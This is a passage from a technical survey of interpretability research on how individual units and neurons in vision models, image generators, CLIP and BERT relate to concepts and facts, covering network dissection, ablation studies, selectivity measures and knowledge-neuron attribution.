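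Unit 150 was one of the airplane units, although the training data had no label for airplanes. Five of the 365 scene classes concerned aviation, such as "runway" and "hangar", but their pictures did not always contain an airplane. These classes make up 1.4% of the pictures, so airplanes probably cover well under 1% of the pixels. The unit's IoU with airplanes was 9.0%. If airplanes cover 0.5% of the pixels, about 12% of the unit's active region is on airplanes, 25 times what chance would give, and the region covers about a quarter of all airplane pixels.

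Bau and colleagues also tested the unit on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes that the network had not seen in training. They classified a photograph as an airplane if the unit's highest activation anywhere in it was above 23.4. The balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on airplanes and on everything else, was 85.6%. This is strong evidence that the unit's link with airplanes extends beyond the original scenes. But only 2 of the 1,000 classes are airplanes, so the unit has the same problem as the Monarch unit in AlexNet. If it were equally accurate on both groups, only about one in 85 photographs above the threshold would come from an airplane class.

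### Removing units from the classifier

Bau and colleagues tested what the units did by setting each one in the last convolutional layer to zero and measuring how well the network could still tell each scene class from all the others. Guessing would score 50% on this test. The four units with the largest effect on "ski resort" were those network dissection had matched with snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed larger groups of units without retraining the network.

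| Units in the last convolutional layer | "Ski resort" against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing four units, less than 1% of the layer, took away more than half of the network's advantage over guessing. Removing 20 units also had a fairly specific effect. It lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, which is about 250 more errors on the 36,500 test pictures. Only 100 of those pictures show ski resorts, so at least 150 of the new errors were in other classes, but this is a small loss across 364 classes.

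The results were similar for the other 364 classes. Without the 20 units most important to a class, accuracy for that class averaged 53.0%, and with only those 20 it was 3.6 points lower than in the intact network. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on the training pictures and measured the effect on separate ones, so luck in choosing the units cannot explain these figures.

When tested by intervention, the network's ability to recognise a scene class depends on a small set of units, but the sets for different classes overlap. With 20 units listed for each of 365 classes, each of the 512 units appears on about 14 lists on average. The network seems to recognise a scene by a combination of units that it also uses for other scenes. This is a distributed code at the level of scenes, even if single units track objects.

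The experiment provides less evidence about the concepts. Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect on the "ski resort" class, not by their labels, so a unit that mattered to that class for some other reason would have passed the same test. They also found that units important to many classes tended to match their concepts more closely. This correlation is consistent with the idea that nameable objects are useful building blocks for scenes, but doesn't establish it.

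Some further evidence comes from adversarial images, which are pictures with tiny changes, invisible to people, that cause a network to misclassify them. When Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom, activations fell in the snow, mountain, house and tree units and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 such images, the units that changed most were those important to the original class or the false one. The "bed" unit was active where there was no bed, so its label holds for ordinary photographs but not for every possible input.

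### Trees and doors in an image generator

Removing a unit from a scene classifier changes only which scene the classifier chooses, so the effect on the concept itself is hard to see. An image generator allows a more direct test. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into pictures, and a second network, which learns to distinguish these pictures from real ones. No one labels the pictures. The generator's units are active before the picture exists, so a unit's IoU with "tree" measures how closely its active region matches the places where later layers draw trees.

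The 2020 study found the most object classes in a middle layer, rather than the last one, of a generator trained on photographs of kitchens. One unit was active mainly where windows appeared, and a threshold on its activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture would have a large window. But the generator often drew large windows when this unit was inactive, so other units could probably produce them too.

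Bau and colleagues then took a generator trained on photographs of churches, picked the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees from a layer of 512, and set them to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed in place, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. This is better evidence than the ski resort experiment that a concept unit has the function its label suggests, because the units were labeled first and the intervention then changed what the label named. Nearly half the tree area remained, so these 20 units were not the only source of trees.

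Bau and colleagues could also add objects by forcing 20 door units, chosen by IoU, to high activations at one location at a time. The generator drew a door when the location was on a building, matching the door's size and style to the building, and it did so most readily where there was already a window. The same activations produced almost nothing on a tree or in the sky. Later layers therefore combine the signal from the door units with information about the surroundings, and can cancel it. The 2018 study had reported the same effect but did not explain how the later layers suppress the signal.

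That earlier study chose units by their average causal effect rather than by IoU. It defined the effect of a set of units as the area of an object when the units are on minus its area when they are off, adjusted for how common the object is. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, so testing every set was impossible. Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a setting between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it, and adjusted all the settings together by gradient descent to increase the effect, with a penalty that kept them small.

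In pictures of conference rooms, removing 20 units chosen in this way erased most people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or fewer but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned to treat some objects as essential to a scene. Alternatively, these objects may depend on more units. In a generator of dining rooms, 31 units in one layer matched tables or parts of tables, and in a generator of living rooms, 65 matched sofas, so removing 20 could leave many others working.

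An experiment on flaws in generated pictures gives the best comparison with random units. In about ten minutes, the researchers looked through the top images of 512 units and picked out 20 that were active on visible defects. Removing these units lowered the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how much generated pictures differ statistically from real photographs, from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired picture to the original in 72.4% of judgements, and the picture made without the random units in 49.9%.

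### Objections to dissection

The philosopher Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that the case for single concept units is weak. He says that even the best examples in the 2017 paper have an IoU of only about 30%, and that Bau and colleagues gave no reason for setting the cut-off at 4%. He is right to question the cut-off, since how hard it is to meet depends heavily on how common the concept is. His objection to the low scores is less convincing, because two regions of equal size that share half their area have an IoU of only 33%, and the fixed threshold keeps the score low for any common object. In *GAN Dissection*, where Bau and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each pairing of unit and concept, one table unit reached 34%. That score would have been impossible under the 1% rule if tables covered more than about 3% of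 the pixels, as they surely do in dining-room pictures.

Freiesleben also objects that only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off, even in ResNet, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. The later studies also found few matches. In the kitchen generator's best layer, 67 of 512 units passed, and the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 matched 93 of 1,825 concepts. A scene classifier does not need every concept on such a list, and some concepts may cover too much of the picture to pass. The network could also represent missing concepts as patterns over many units, which a method that scores units one at a time would not find.

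A unit can also go unlabeled because the concept list lacks the right word. In the living-room generator, people gave 201 of 512 units a consistent name, but network dissection found a label with an IoU above 5% for only 154 of these. One of the units without a confident label was always active on white bars at the top and bottom of the image, which the segmentation network had no class for. The human and automatic labels matched exactly for 104 units, and most of the other labels were close, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". A second group of workers accepted 149 of the 154 automatic labels.

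Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that the best match from the fixed list may still be wrong, because the best of a limited set of explanations need not be true. Philosophers of science call this the "bad lot" argument. Letting people name the regions freely would not fully solve the problem, because one region fits many descriptions. Räz suggests that where a person sees a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The 2017 paper reports a similar case, a GoogLeNet unit that was active on both jets and white ellipsoids. Testing unit 150 on new photographs of airliners doesn't settle what it tracks either, since a detector of shiny tubes would also do well on them. Photographs of tubes that are not airplanes would be a better test, and Räz proposes synthetic datasets as one way to separate such possibilities.

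Conversely, many units can match the same concept. Freiesleben counts up to 37 "airplane" units in ResNet. They could be copies of one another, or each could respond to a different view or type of airplane. Zhou and colleagues saw that units for the same object responded to different appearances of it, which favours the second explanation, but they did not test whether the network needed all of them. In either case, finding one airplane unit does not show that the network's information about airplanes is in that unit.

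Freiesleben's main objection is that a match between a unit and a concept does not show the unit's function. He argues that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or changing it affects how the network uses the concept. He cites ablations from 2018 in which removing units lowered accuracy on a class by only about 8% on average, and he predicts that removing all 37 airplane units would hardly affect ResNet's ability to detect airplanes. The 2020 results for VGG-16 show that removing 20 units at once can have a far larger effect on a scene class, but they don't test his prediction because the researchers grouped units by their importance to a scene rather than by a shared label such as "airplane".

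The generator experiments come closer to meeting both requirements, and Freiesleben calls *GAN Dissection* a strong step in the right direction. They show that sets of about 20 units in a layer of 512 can control how much of an object appears. These sets are small, but they are not single units, and whether the object appears also depends on the rest of the picture.

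## Whether selective units matter in vision models, 2018 onwards

If an image classifier relies on its most selective units, removing those units should do the most damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and a 50-layer ResNet for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They gave each unit a selectivity index:

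selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

Here μmax is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μrest is its average activation for all the other classes. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and a unit active for only one class scores 1. A score of 0.5 means that μmax is three times μrest.

Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error on test pictures rose. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units mattered less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. The results were similar with mutual information, which also counts information a unit carries about several classes.

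They also found that networks which memorise depend more on individual units. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks with the same design and ordinary training data, the five that did best on new pictures lost accuracy more slowly as units were removed than the five that did worst.

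Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may harm a network, and that studying them may be a misleading way to understand it. But they measured selectivity only for the classes the networks were trained to recognise, and cautioned that the result might not extend to units selective for other features. Those would include most of the concept units found by network dissection.

### Damage to single classes

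Average accuracy over all classes can hide a large drop in one of them, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured accuracy for each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, they removed a unit that was active on beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on "bedroom" by 15. The overall drop is equivalent to losing 73 points in a single class, so these two classes account for about half of the net loss.

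Removing a unit that was active on waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

Looking only at the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the effect of any ablation, because some class will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer's axes at random, as in the network dissection study, and zeroing one rotated axis at a time. This reduced accuracy on the worst-hit classes less than removing actual units did.

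They also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose removal did the most further damage to performance on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. They did not describe measuring the damage on separate pictures from those used to choose the units, so chance may account for part of these drops. The later VGG-16 experiment used separate pictures and also found large drops for single scene classes.

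Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more accuracy its worst-hit class tended to lose. Concept labels also helped predict which class a unit affected most. A simple classifier trained on the network dissection scores of units in three networks predicted this class correctly for 38.7% of the units in two other networks, compared with about 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random.

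This reply is less convincing for CIFAR-10, which Zhou and colleagues did not test. With only ten classes, a 23-point drop in accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, so the damage would be much easier to see in the average. The negative correlation there may instead arise because units in early layers respond to simple patterns that help the network recognize many classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered to most classes, some to particular classes, and some to none.

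How much a class depends on single units also varies with the training method. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet using dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step, in the last convolutional layer. Removing a unit from that layer then reduced accuracy on the most affected class much less, and network dissection found far fewer interpretable units. The network's overall accuracy was 2% lower, so it could perform nearly as well with information spread across more units.

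### Networks trained to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a unit that was present throughout training. It can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term for selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

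A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks from different random starting points at each setting. The table shows the results of penalising selectivity. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | Reduction in mean selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | up 2.0 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | no significant change |
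| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 20-fold | down about 2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | down 0.5 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | down about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity, by contrast, lowered accuracy. In ResNet-18, even the smallest reward did so, and a strong one cut accuracy from about 52% to about 25%.

A network could reduce the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to mixtures of units, as network B in the earlier example spreads "this text is in German" over two units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective mixture. The selectivity of that mixture also fell as the penalty increased, so the networks had not moved all of their selectivity into mixtures. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective mixture was about equally selective at every penalty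 strength. Network dissection finds most of its object units in late layers, and there the training may have mainly spread the class information over more units.

These experiments show that image classifiers can reach high accuracy with units that are much less selective, at least on small benchmark datasets. The results are compatible with the ablation results of Zhou and colleagues, because a network that has developed a bed unit may depend on it to recognise bedrooms even if different training would have produced an equally accurate network without one. The experiments also concern selectivity for classes rather than concepts. A bed unit may be active for bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels, which would lower its selectivity index for any one of them.

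### Hits and false alarms

The selectivity index can also make a unit look more selective than it is. Gale and colleagues calculated it for the AlexNet unit whose 60 most strongly activating images included 59 of Monarch butterflies. The unit scored 0.92, which means its average activation was 24 times as high for Monarchs as for other images. The table shows how well the unit would work as a detector at two thresholds.

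| Images accepted as Monarchs | Hits | False alarms | Share of accepted images that are Monarchs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit's top 60 | 59 (5% of Monarchs) | 1 | 98% |
| All images that activate the unit | 1,169 (94% of Monarchs) | about 120,000 (17% of other images) | about 1% |

The looser threshold includes nearly all the Monarch images, along with about 100 other images for each one. The selectivity index is high because most other images don't activate the unit at all, which keeps their average activation low even though 17% do.

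In AlexNet's last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9 on the index, but only 14 had a precision above 90% on their strongest images. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its strongest images was orangutans, at 14%. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a unit is specific to one class, which makes it harder to interpret the finding that selectivity and importance are unrelated.

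Gale and colleagues also used a much stricter measure, the share of a class's images that activate a unit more strongly than any image from another class. The best hidden unit they found in AlexNet scored only 8%, but some small recurrent networks trained to recall lists of words have units that perfectly separate one letter or word from all the others. Gale and colleagues suggest that these networks need such units because they hold several words in memory at once, and overlapping patterns would be hard to tell apart. An image classifier handles one picture at a time. However, the recurrent networks were far smaller, which could explain the difference instead.

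Gale and colleagues also tested units that network dissection had labelled as bus detectors, using 100,000 photographs of which 300 showed buses. One of the best, in a VGG-16 trained on scenes, was active on 99% of the bus photographs but also on 49% of the others. Buses appeared in 53 of the 100 photographs that activated it most strongly, when chance would give fewer than one, so the label is at least partly accurate. The 49% figure is also higher than the false-alarm rate would be under network dissection's definition, because Gale and colleagues counted any activation above zero, whereas network dissection counts only the strongest activations.

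These results count against treating a hidden unit as a reliable detector on its own. But later layers add up signals from many units, so a unit that is on average far more active for Monarchs can contribute useful evidence even if it often responds to other things.

### Combining units to find a concept

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much better a combination of units tracks a concept than the best single unit does. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and the labelled pictures from network dissection. For each of 682 concepts, they learned one weight per unit and predicted whether each pixel showed the concept:

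prediction = σ(w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + …)

Here bₖ is 1 where unit k is above its threshold and 0 elsewhere, wₖ is its learned weight, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. A single unit is the special case in which all the other weights are zero. More weights make it easier to fit the training pictures, so Fong and Vedaldi compared the two methods on separate pictures.

In the last convolutional layer, the combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts, compared with 91.6% in the first layer. When the task was to detect whether a concept appeared anywhere in a picture, the combination did at least as well for 88.1% of concepts in the last layer. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training pictures, or very small objects.

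The advantage of using several units in the pixel task may come partly from the activation threshold. A single unit's active region can miss most of a large object, while several units can each cover a different part. The threshold cannot explain the whole-picture results, which used average activations without one. The pixel scores also included only pictures that contained the concept, so they did not count false alarms in other pictures, which were the main problem in Gale and colleagues' tests.

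A small part of the layer was often enough. In the last convolutional layer, which has 256 units, pixel scores peaked with 8 units for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Individual units also served several concepts. One responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and about 15% of first-layer units were each the best single unit for at least 20 concepts.

This method locates concepts by reading them from unit activations, and the network itself may combine its units differently. Single-unit scores were still informative, because for 82% of concepts in the last layer, units that tracked the concept better on their own tended to receive larger weights in the combination. For objects, the evidence suggests a code between one unit per concept and a pattern over the whole layer.

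### Describing one unit with several concepts

A single concept may not be enough to describe a unit that responds to several things. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended network dissection by labelling units with formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" tested the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, describing each unit with a logical formula built from a set of 1,105 concepts. There were too many possible formulas to try them all, so the search extended the ten best formulas by one concept at each step and kept the ten best results (beam search). The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Network dissection labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. For the same unit, a ten-concept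 formula reached 0.17 and covered sports grounds such as tennis courts and baseball fields, but excluded football fields.

Some improvement is inevitable, because a longer formula can fit the same active region more closely. Mu and Andreas did not report scores on held-out pictures. The formulas also made units look more distinct. With single-concept labels, 15 units were labelled "pool table", but with three-concept formulas, 97% of the labels were unique to one unit. Three concepts can be chosen from 1,105 in more than 200 million ways, so even two similar units would rarely receive the same formula.

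Mu and Andreas examined the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination, while 31% included unrelated concepts, which makes those units polysemantic. Some formulas that looked incoherent had a common theme. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a unit that responded to vertical rails, which the dataset did not label.

The researchers used the formulas to find ways to fool the network. The unit for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole". Colouring the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole changed the network's answer to "grotto". The formula helped predict this error, but the experiment changed the picture rather than the unit. The same picture fooled several other networks, which suggests the cause was a bias in the training data they shared. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor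 changed the answer to "clean room", but this did not work on the other networks.

In the scene classifier, the better a formula fit a unit, the more accurate the network tended to be on inputs that activated that unit (a correlation of 0.31). In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was negative (−0.60). Many of the language model's most easily described units tracked misleading shortcuts, such as treating the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction.

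Later work addressed two limits of the method. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, point out that the formulas describe only a unit's highest activations, and instead divide the activations into ranges and find a formula for each. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that beam search can miss the best formula and introduces a search guaranteed to find it.

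### Units for people and ideas in CLIP

Unlike the networks discussed so far, which learned from fixed sets of classes, CLIP (released by OpenAI in 2021) learned to match pictures with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) found units in CLIP's image network that responded to the same person or idea in photographs, drawings and images of written words. One responded to Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and the written word "spider". They compared these units with the cells in epilepsy patients that fired for both a celebrity's face and name.

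A unit that responded most strongly to Donald Trump also responded, more weakly, to close associates such as Mike Pence, much as the cell for Mr. T also fired for Dolph Lundgren. Such a unit responds to something broader than one person's appearance, but it is a poor detector of that person at a low threshold because it also picks up the associates.

Written words could also change CLIP's answer. When the researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. We would expect this if units that respond to both objects and their names influence the answer. But the researchers changed the picture rather than a particular unit, so the test does not show how much any one unit contributed.

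### "Concept neurons" in diffusion models

*Cones* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "concept neurons" for individual weights in the attention layers of a diffusion model, rather than for units with activations. A diffusion model generates a picture by gradually removing noise. Given a few photographs of a subject, such as someone's pet, the method uses gradients to choose a small set of weights. Setting these weights to zero makes the model generate that subject in new scenes. Combining the sets for several subjects can put them all in one picture.

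In the church experiment on an image generator, zeroing tree units removed trees, whereas in *Cones* zeroing weights makes the subject appear. The subject may also be new to the model, in which case the weights could not have stored it beforehand. *Cones* is therefore evidence of where a small edit can add a subject, not of where the model already represents one.

### Units in newer vision models

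Progress in image recognition has not made single units easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 units from nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses from people. Participants saw pictures that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. By this test, none of the newer models had units easier to interpret than those of GoogLeNet, from 2014, and neither larger models nor larger training sets helped.

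The test measures whether people can predict a unit's response, not how much the network relies on the unit. It also leaves out intermediate activations, as do other tests based on extreme ones.

Some researchers have moved from single units to concept circuits, which are groups of connected units in successive layers. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) starts from a picture and links units when one affects the other and both respond to similar content. It can find several circuits for one picture, each for a different concept. This fits the evidence that concepts involve several units and that units serve several concepts. But because the method links units partly for responding to similar content, a consistent theme within a circuit is not independent evidence that the network uses the circuit to represent that concept.

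## Knowledge neurons in BERT, 2021 and 2022

Researchers can check whether a unit is active in the part of a picture that shows an airplane. The fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland has no such location in a text, so the search for units that express facts started from the structure of the Transformer. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits the inventors of the Transformer with the idea of viewing a feed-forward layer as a memory, in which the neurons' input vectors are keys and their output vectors are values. Geva and colleagues then examined what the keys and values of a trained language model contained.

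### Keys that match text

Geva and colleagues picked 10 neurons at random from each of the model's 16 layers. They ran the training text, taken from Wikipedia, through the model and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most. For each neuron, one graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the texts fitted a pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, and one neuron in the first layer responded to texts ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, most patterns concerned the subject matter, and one neuron in the last layer responded to texts about television shows. Geva and colleagues also deleted the last word from the top texts of 1,600 neurons. This changed the activations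 less in the upper layers, as one would expect if those neurons depend less on the exact wording.

This evidence has the same weakness as other studies of top-activating examples. Geva and colleagues also did not show the students the top texts for random directions. In the 2013 study of handwritten digits, the top images for random directions had themes as clear as those for individual neurons. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron suggests that many neurons respond to several things, although the patterns can be related. For example, one neuron's two patterns were texts ending in "press" and texts about the news media.

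### Values that favour words

To choose the next word, the model multiplies its final hidden state by a vector for each word in its vocabulary. The larger the product, the more probable the word. Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output vector by the same word vectors and took the word with the largest product. They then checked whether this word came next in the text that activated the neuron most.

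In layers 1 to 10 the two words almost never matched, but in the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%. Picking a word at random from the vocabulary would succeed in 0.0004% of cases, but this baseline is easy to beat, because a few common words make up much of any text and a neuron that favours one of them will often be right by chance. Pairing each input vector with the output vector of a different neuron would have been a better comparison. On the other hand, requiring a single favoured word to match a single next word is strict. Of the 100 neurons with the strongest preference for one word, 46 favoured a word that came next in at least one of their top 50 texts. One favoured "part", which came next in 92% of its top texts, as in "owing in large part".

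In at least 68% of the examples tested, the top-ranked word in the whole layer's output differed from the top-ranked word of every neuron in the layer. When a neuron's top word did match the layer's, it was usually a common word such as "the" or "of". The model therefore seems to build most predictions from many neurons, which makes it less obvious that a handful could account for a fact.

A follow-up study by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, listed the 30 highest-scoring words for each output vector, rather than only the top one. It covered 160 neurons in the same Wikipedia model and 120 in GPT-2. Annotators could assign 55% of the words to a concept in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2. The top words for one GPT-2 neuron included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". This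 time the study also tested random vectors with the same average and spread as the real ones, and annotators could assign only 23% and 16% of their words to a concept. The summed output of a whole layer was harder to interpret than the output vectors of single neurons.

The study also worked out how one neuron changes the prediction. Suppose the hidden state is x, the neuron has activation mᵢ and output vector vᵢ, and e_w is the vector for word w. Adding the neuron's output gives

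p(w) ∝ exp(e_w·x) × exp(mᵢ e_w·vᵢ)

The first factor is the weight the word would have had without the neuron. The second is the neuron's contribution, which multiplies that weight before the model rescales all the weights into probabilities that add up to 1. If e_w·vᵢ is 0.35 and the activation is 2, the factor is exp(0.7), or about 2, so the neuron doubles the word's weight. This calculation assumes the model predicts directly from this hidden state, but later layers can still change it.

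To test whether the words a neuron promotes matter, Geva and colleagues picked ten GPT-2 neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" and held their activations at 3. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke offensive text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, and the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Ten neurons chosen by an automatic toxicity rating lowered the share only to 52.7%, so the choice of neurons mattered. As with the door units in the image generator, the experiment shows what these neurons can do when forced on, but not how much the model normally relies on them.

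### From a fact to a list of neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) extended the key-value view to facts and to BERT, which fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. They proposed that BERT stores facts in its feed-forward layers and expresses each fact through a few "knowledge neurons". BERT-base has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, or 36,864 in total.

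Dai and colleagues started with a three-part fact, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and turned it into a sentence with a blank for the answer, here "The capital of Ireland is __". BERT assigns a probability to every word that could fill the blank. They estimated how much each neuron, at the position of the blank, contributed to the probability of "Dublin". For this they used integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) had introduced to measure how much each part of an input, such as a pixel, contributes to a network's output.

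A gradient is the slope of the output, or how fast the output changes when one quantity changes slightly. The slope at the actual value can be misleading because the output may have levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole path from a baseline to the actual value, then multiplies it by the distance between them. With a baseline of 0, the average slope in this example is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

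For a neuron w with actual activation w̄, Dai and colleagues used zero as the baseline:

Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

P′ is the slope of the probability of "Dublin" with respect to the neuron's activation, and α moves the activation from zero to its actual value. They approximated the integral by taking the slope at 20 evenly spaced points:

Attr(w) ≈ (w̄ / 20) × [P′(w̄/20) + P′(2w̄/20) + … + P′(w̄)]

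Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under four other sets of conditions. The procedure for finding knowledge neurons doesn't depend on these proofs, but a different attribution method could select different neurons.

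Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least 20% as high as the top neuron for that sentence. Some of these could be responding to the grammar or to a particular word, so they repeated the process with other phrasings of the fact and kept only the neurons that most phrasings had in common. With nine phrasings and a sharing threshold of 70%, a neuron must pass in at least seven. For the capital of Ireland, this left neuron 2141 in layer 9 and neuron 1122 in layer 10.

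Comparing phrasings removes neurons that respond to incidental wording, but every phrasing still involves Ireland, the idea of a capital, and the answer "Dublin". A neuron that promotes "Dublin" in any context could therefore pass the comparison, as could one that promotes capital cities in general. Sentences about other facts would help separate these possibilities. The planned improvements to *knowledge neurons*, an open-source replication of the method, include negative examples that express "a different fact in the same way".

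### Why about four neurons

Dai and colleagues applied the method to 27,738 facts from ParaRel, a dataset of fill-in-the-blank sentences. The facts covered 34 relations, such as capital, place of birth and developer, with about nine phrasings for each relation. They found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, about 0.01% of the total, mostly in the top layers.

The average of 4.13 neurons per fact depends partly on the settings, so it does not measure how many neurons BERT uses to express a fact. For each relation, Dai and colleagues started with a sharing threshold of 70% and adjusted it in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact lay between 2 and 5. A target of 20 to 50 would have produced larger sets.

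The rule for the attribution score can also hide a contribution that many neurons share. If the top neuron scored 0.05, the cut-off would be 0.01. A hundred neurons scoring 0.002 each would all fall below it, even though their scores add up to 0.2, four times the top neuron's score. Readers would need the scores of all 36,864 neurons to see how the contributions are distributed.

The overlap between the sets is more informative than their size. Dai and colleagues compared their neurons with a baseline that ranked neurons by activation alone and used a sharing threshold tuned in the same way.

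| | Attribution scores | Activation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

When Dai and colleagues ranked neurons by activation alone, even facts with different relations shared almost half of their neurons, so high activation is a poor sign that a neuron matters to a specific fact. Ranking by attribution score gave different neurons for different relations, but facts with the same relation still shared about 30% of their neurons. Two random sets of four neurons would share about 0.0005 neurons on average. Some knowledge neurons for the capital of Ireland are therefore probably involved in expressing capitals more generally.

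### Zeroing and doubling

Dai and colleagues tested whether a fact's knowledge neurons affect the answer by setting all their activations to zero and, in a separate test, doubling them. The table shows the average change in the probability of the correct answer, relative to its original value.

| Neurons changed | Set to zero | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | −29.03% | +31.17% |
| Most active neurons (baseline) | −1.47% | −1.27% |

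The baseline rules out the possibility that zeroing any four highly active neurons would have the same effect. But zeroing the knowledge neurons still left about 71% of the answer's probability on average, so the rest of the network could support the answer without them. For example, if BERT gave "Dublin" a probability of 50%, a relative fall of 29% would leave it at about 36%, which could still be the highest of any word.

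There is also a problem with using this result to confirm the selection. Integrated gradients has a property called completeness: the scores of all the quantities that vary along the path add up to the total change in the output. If only one neuron varies, as in the formula Dai and colleagues printed, its score must equal the whole change:

Attr(w) = P(w̄) − P(0)

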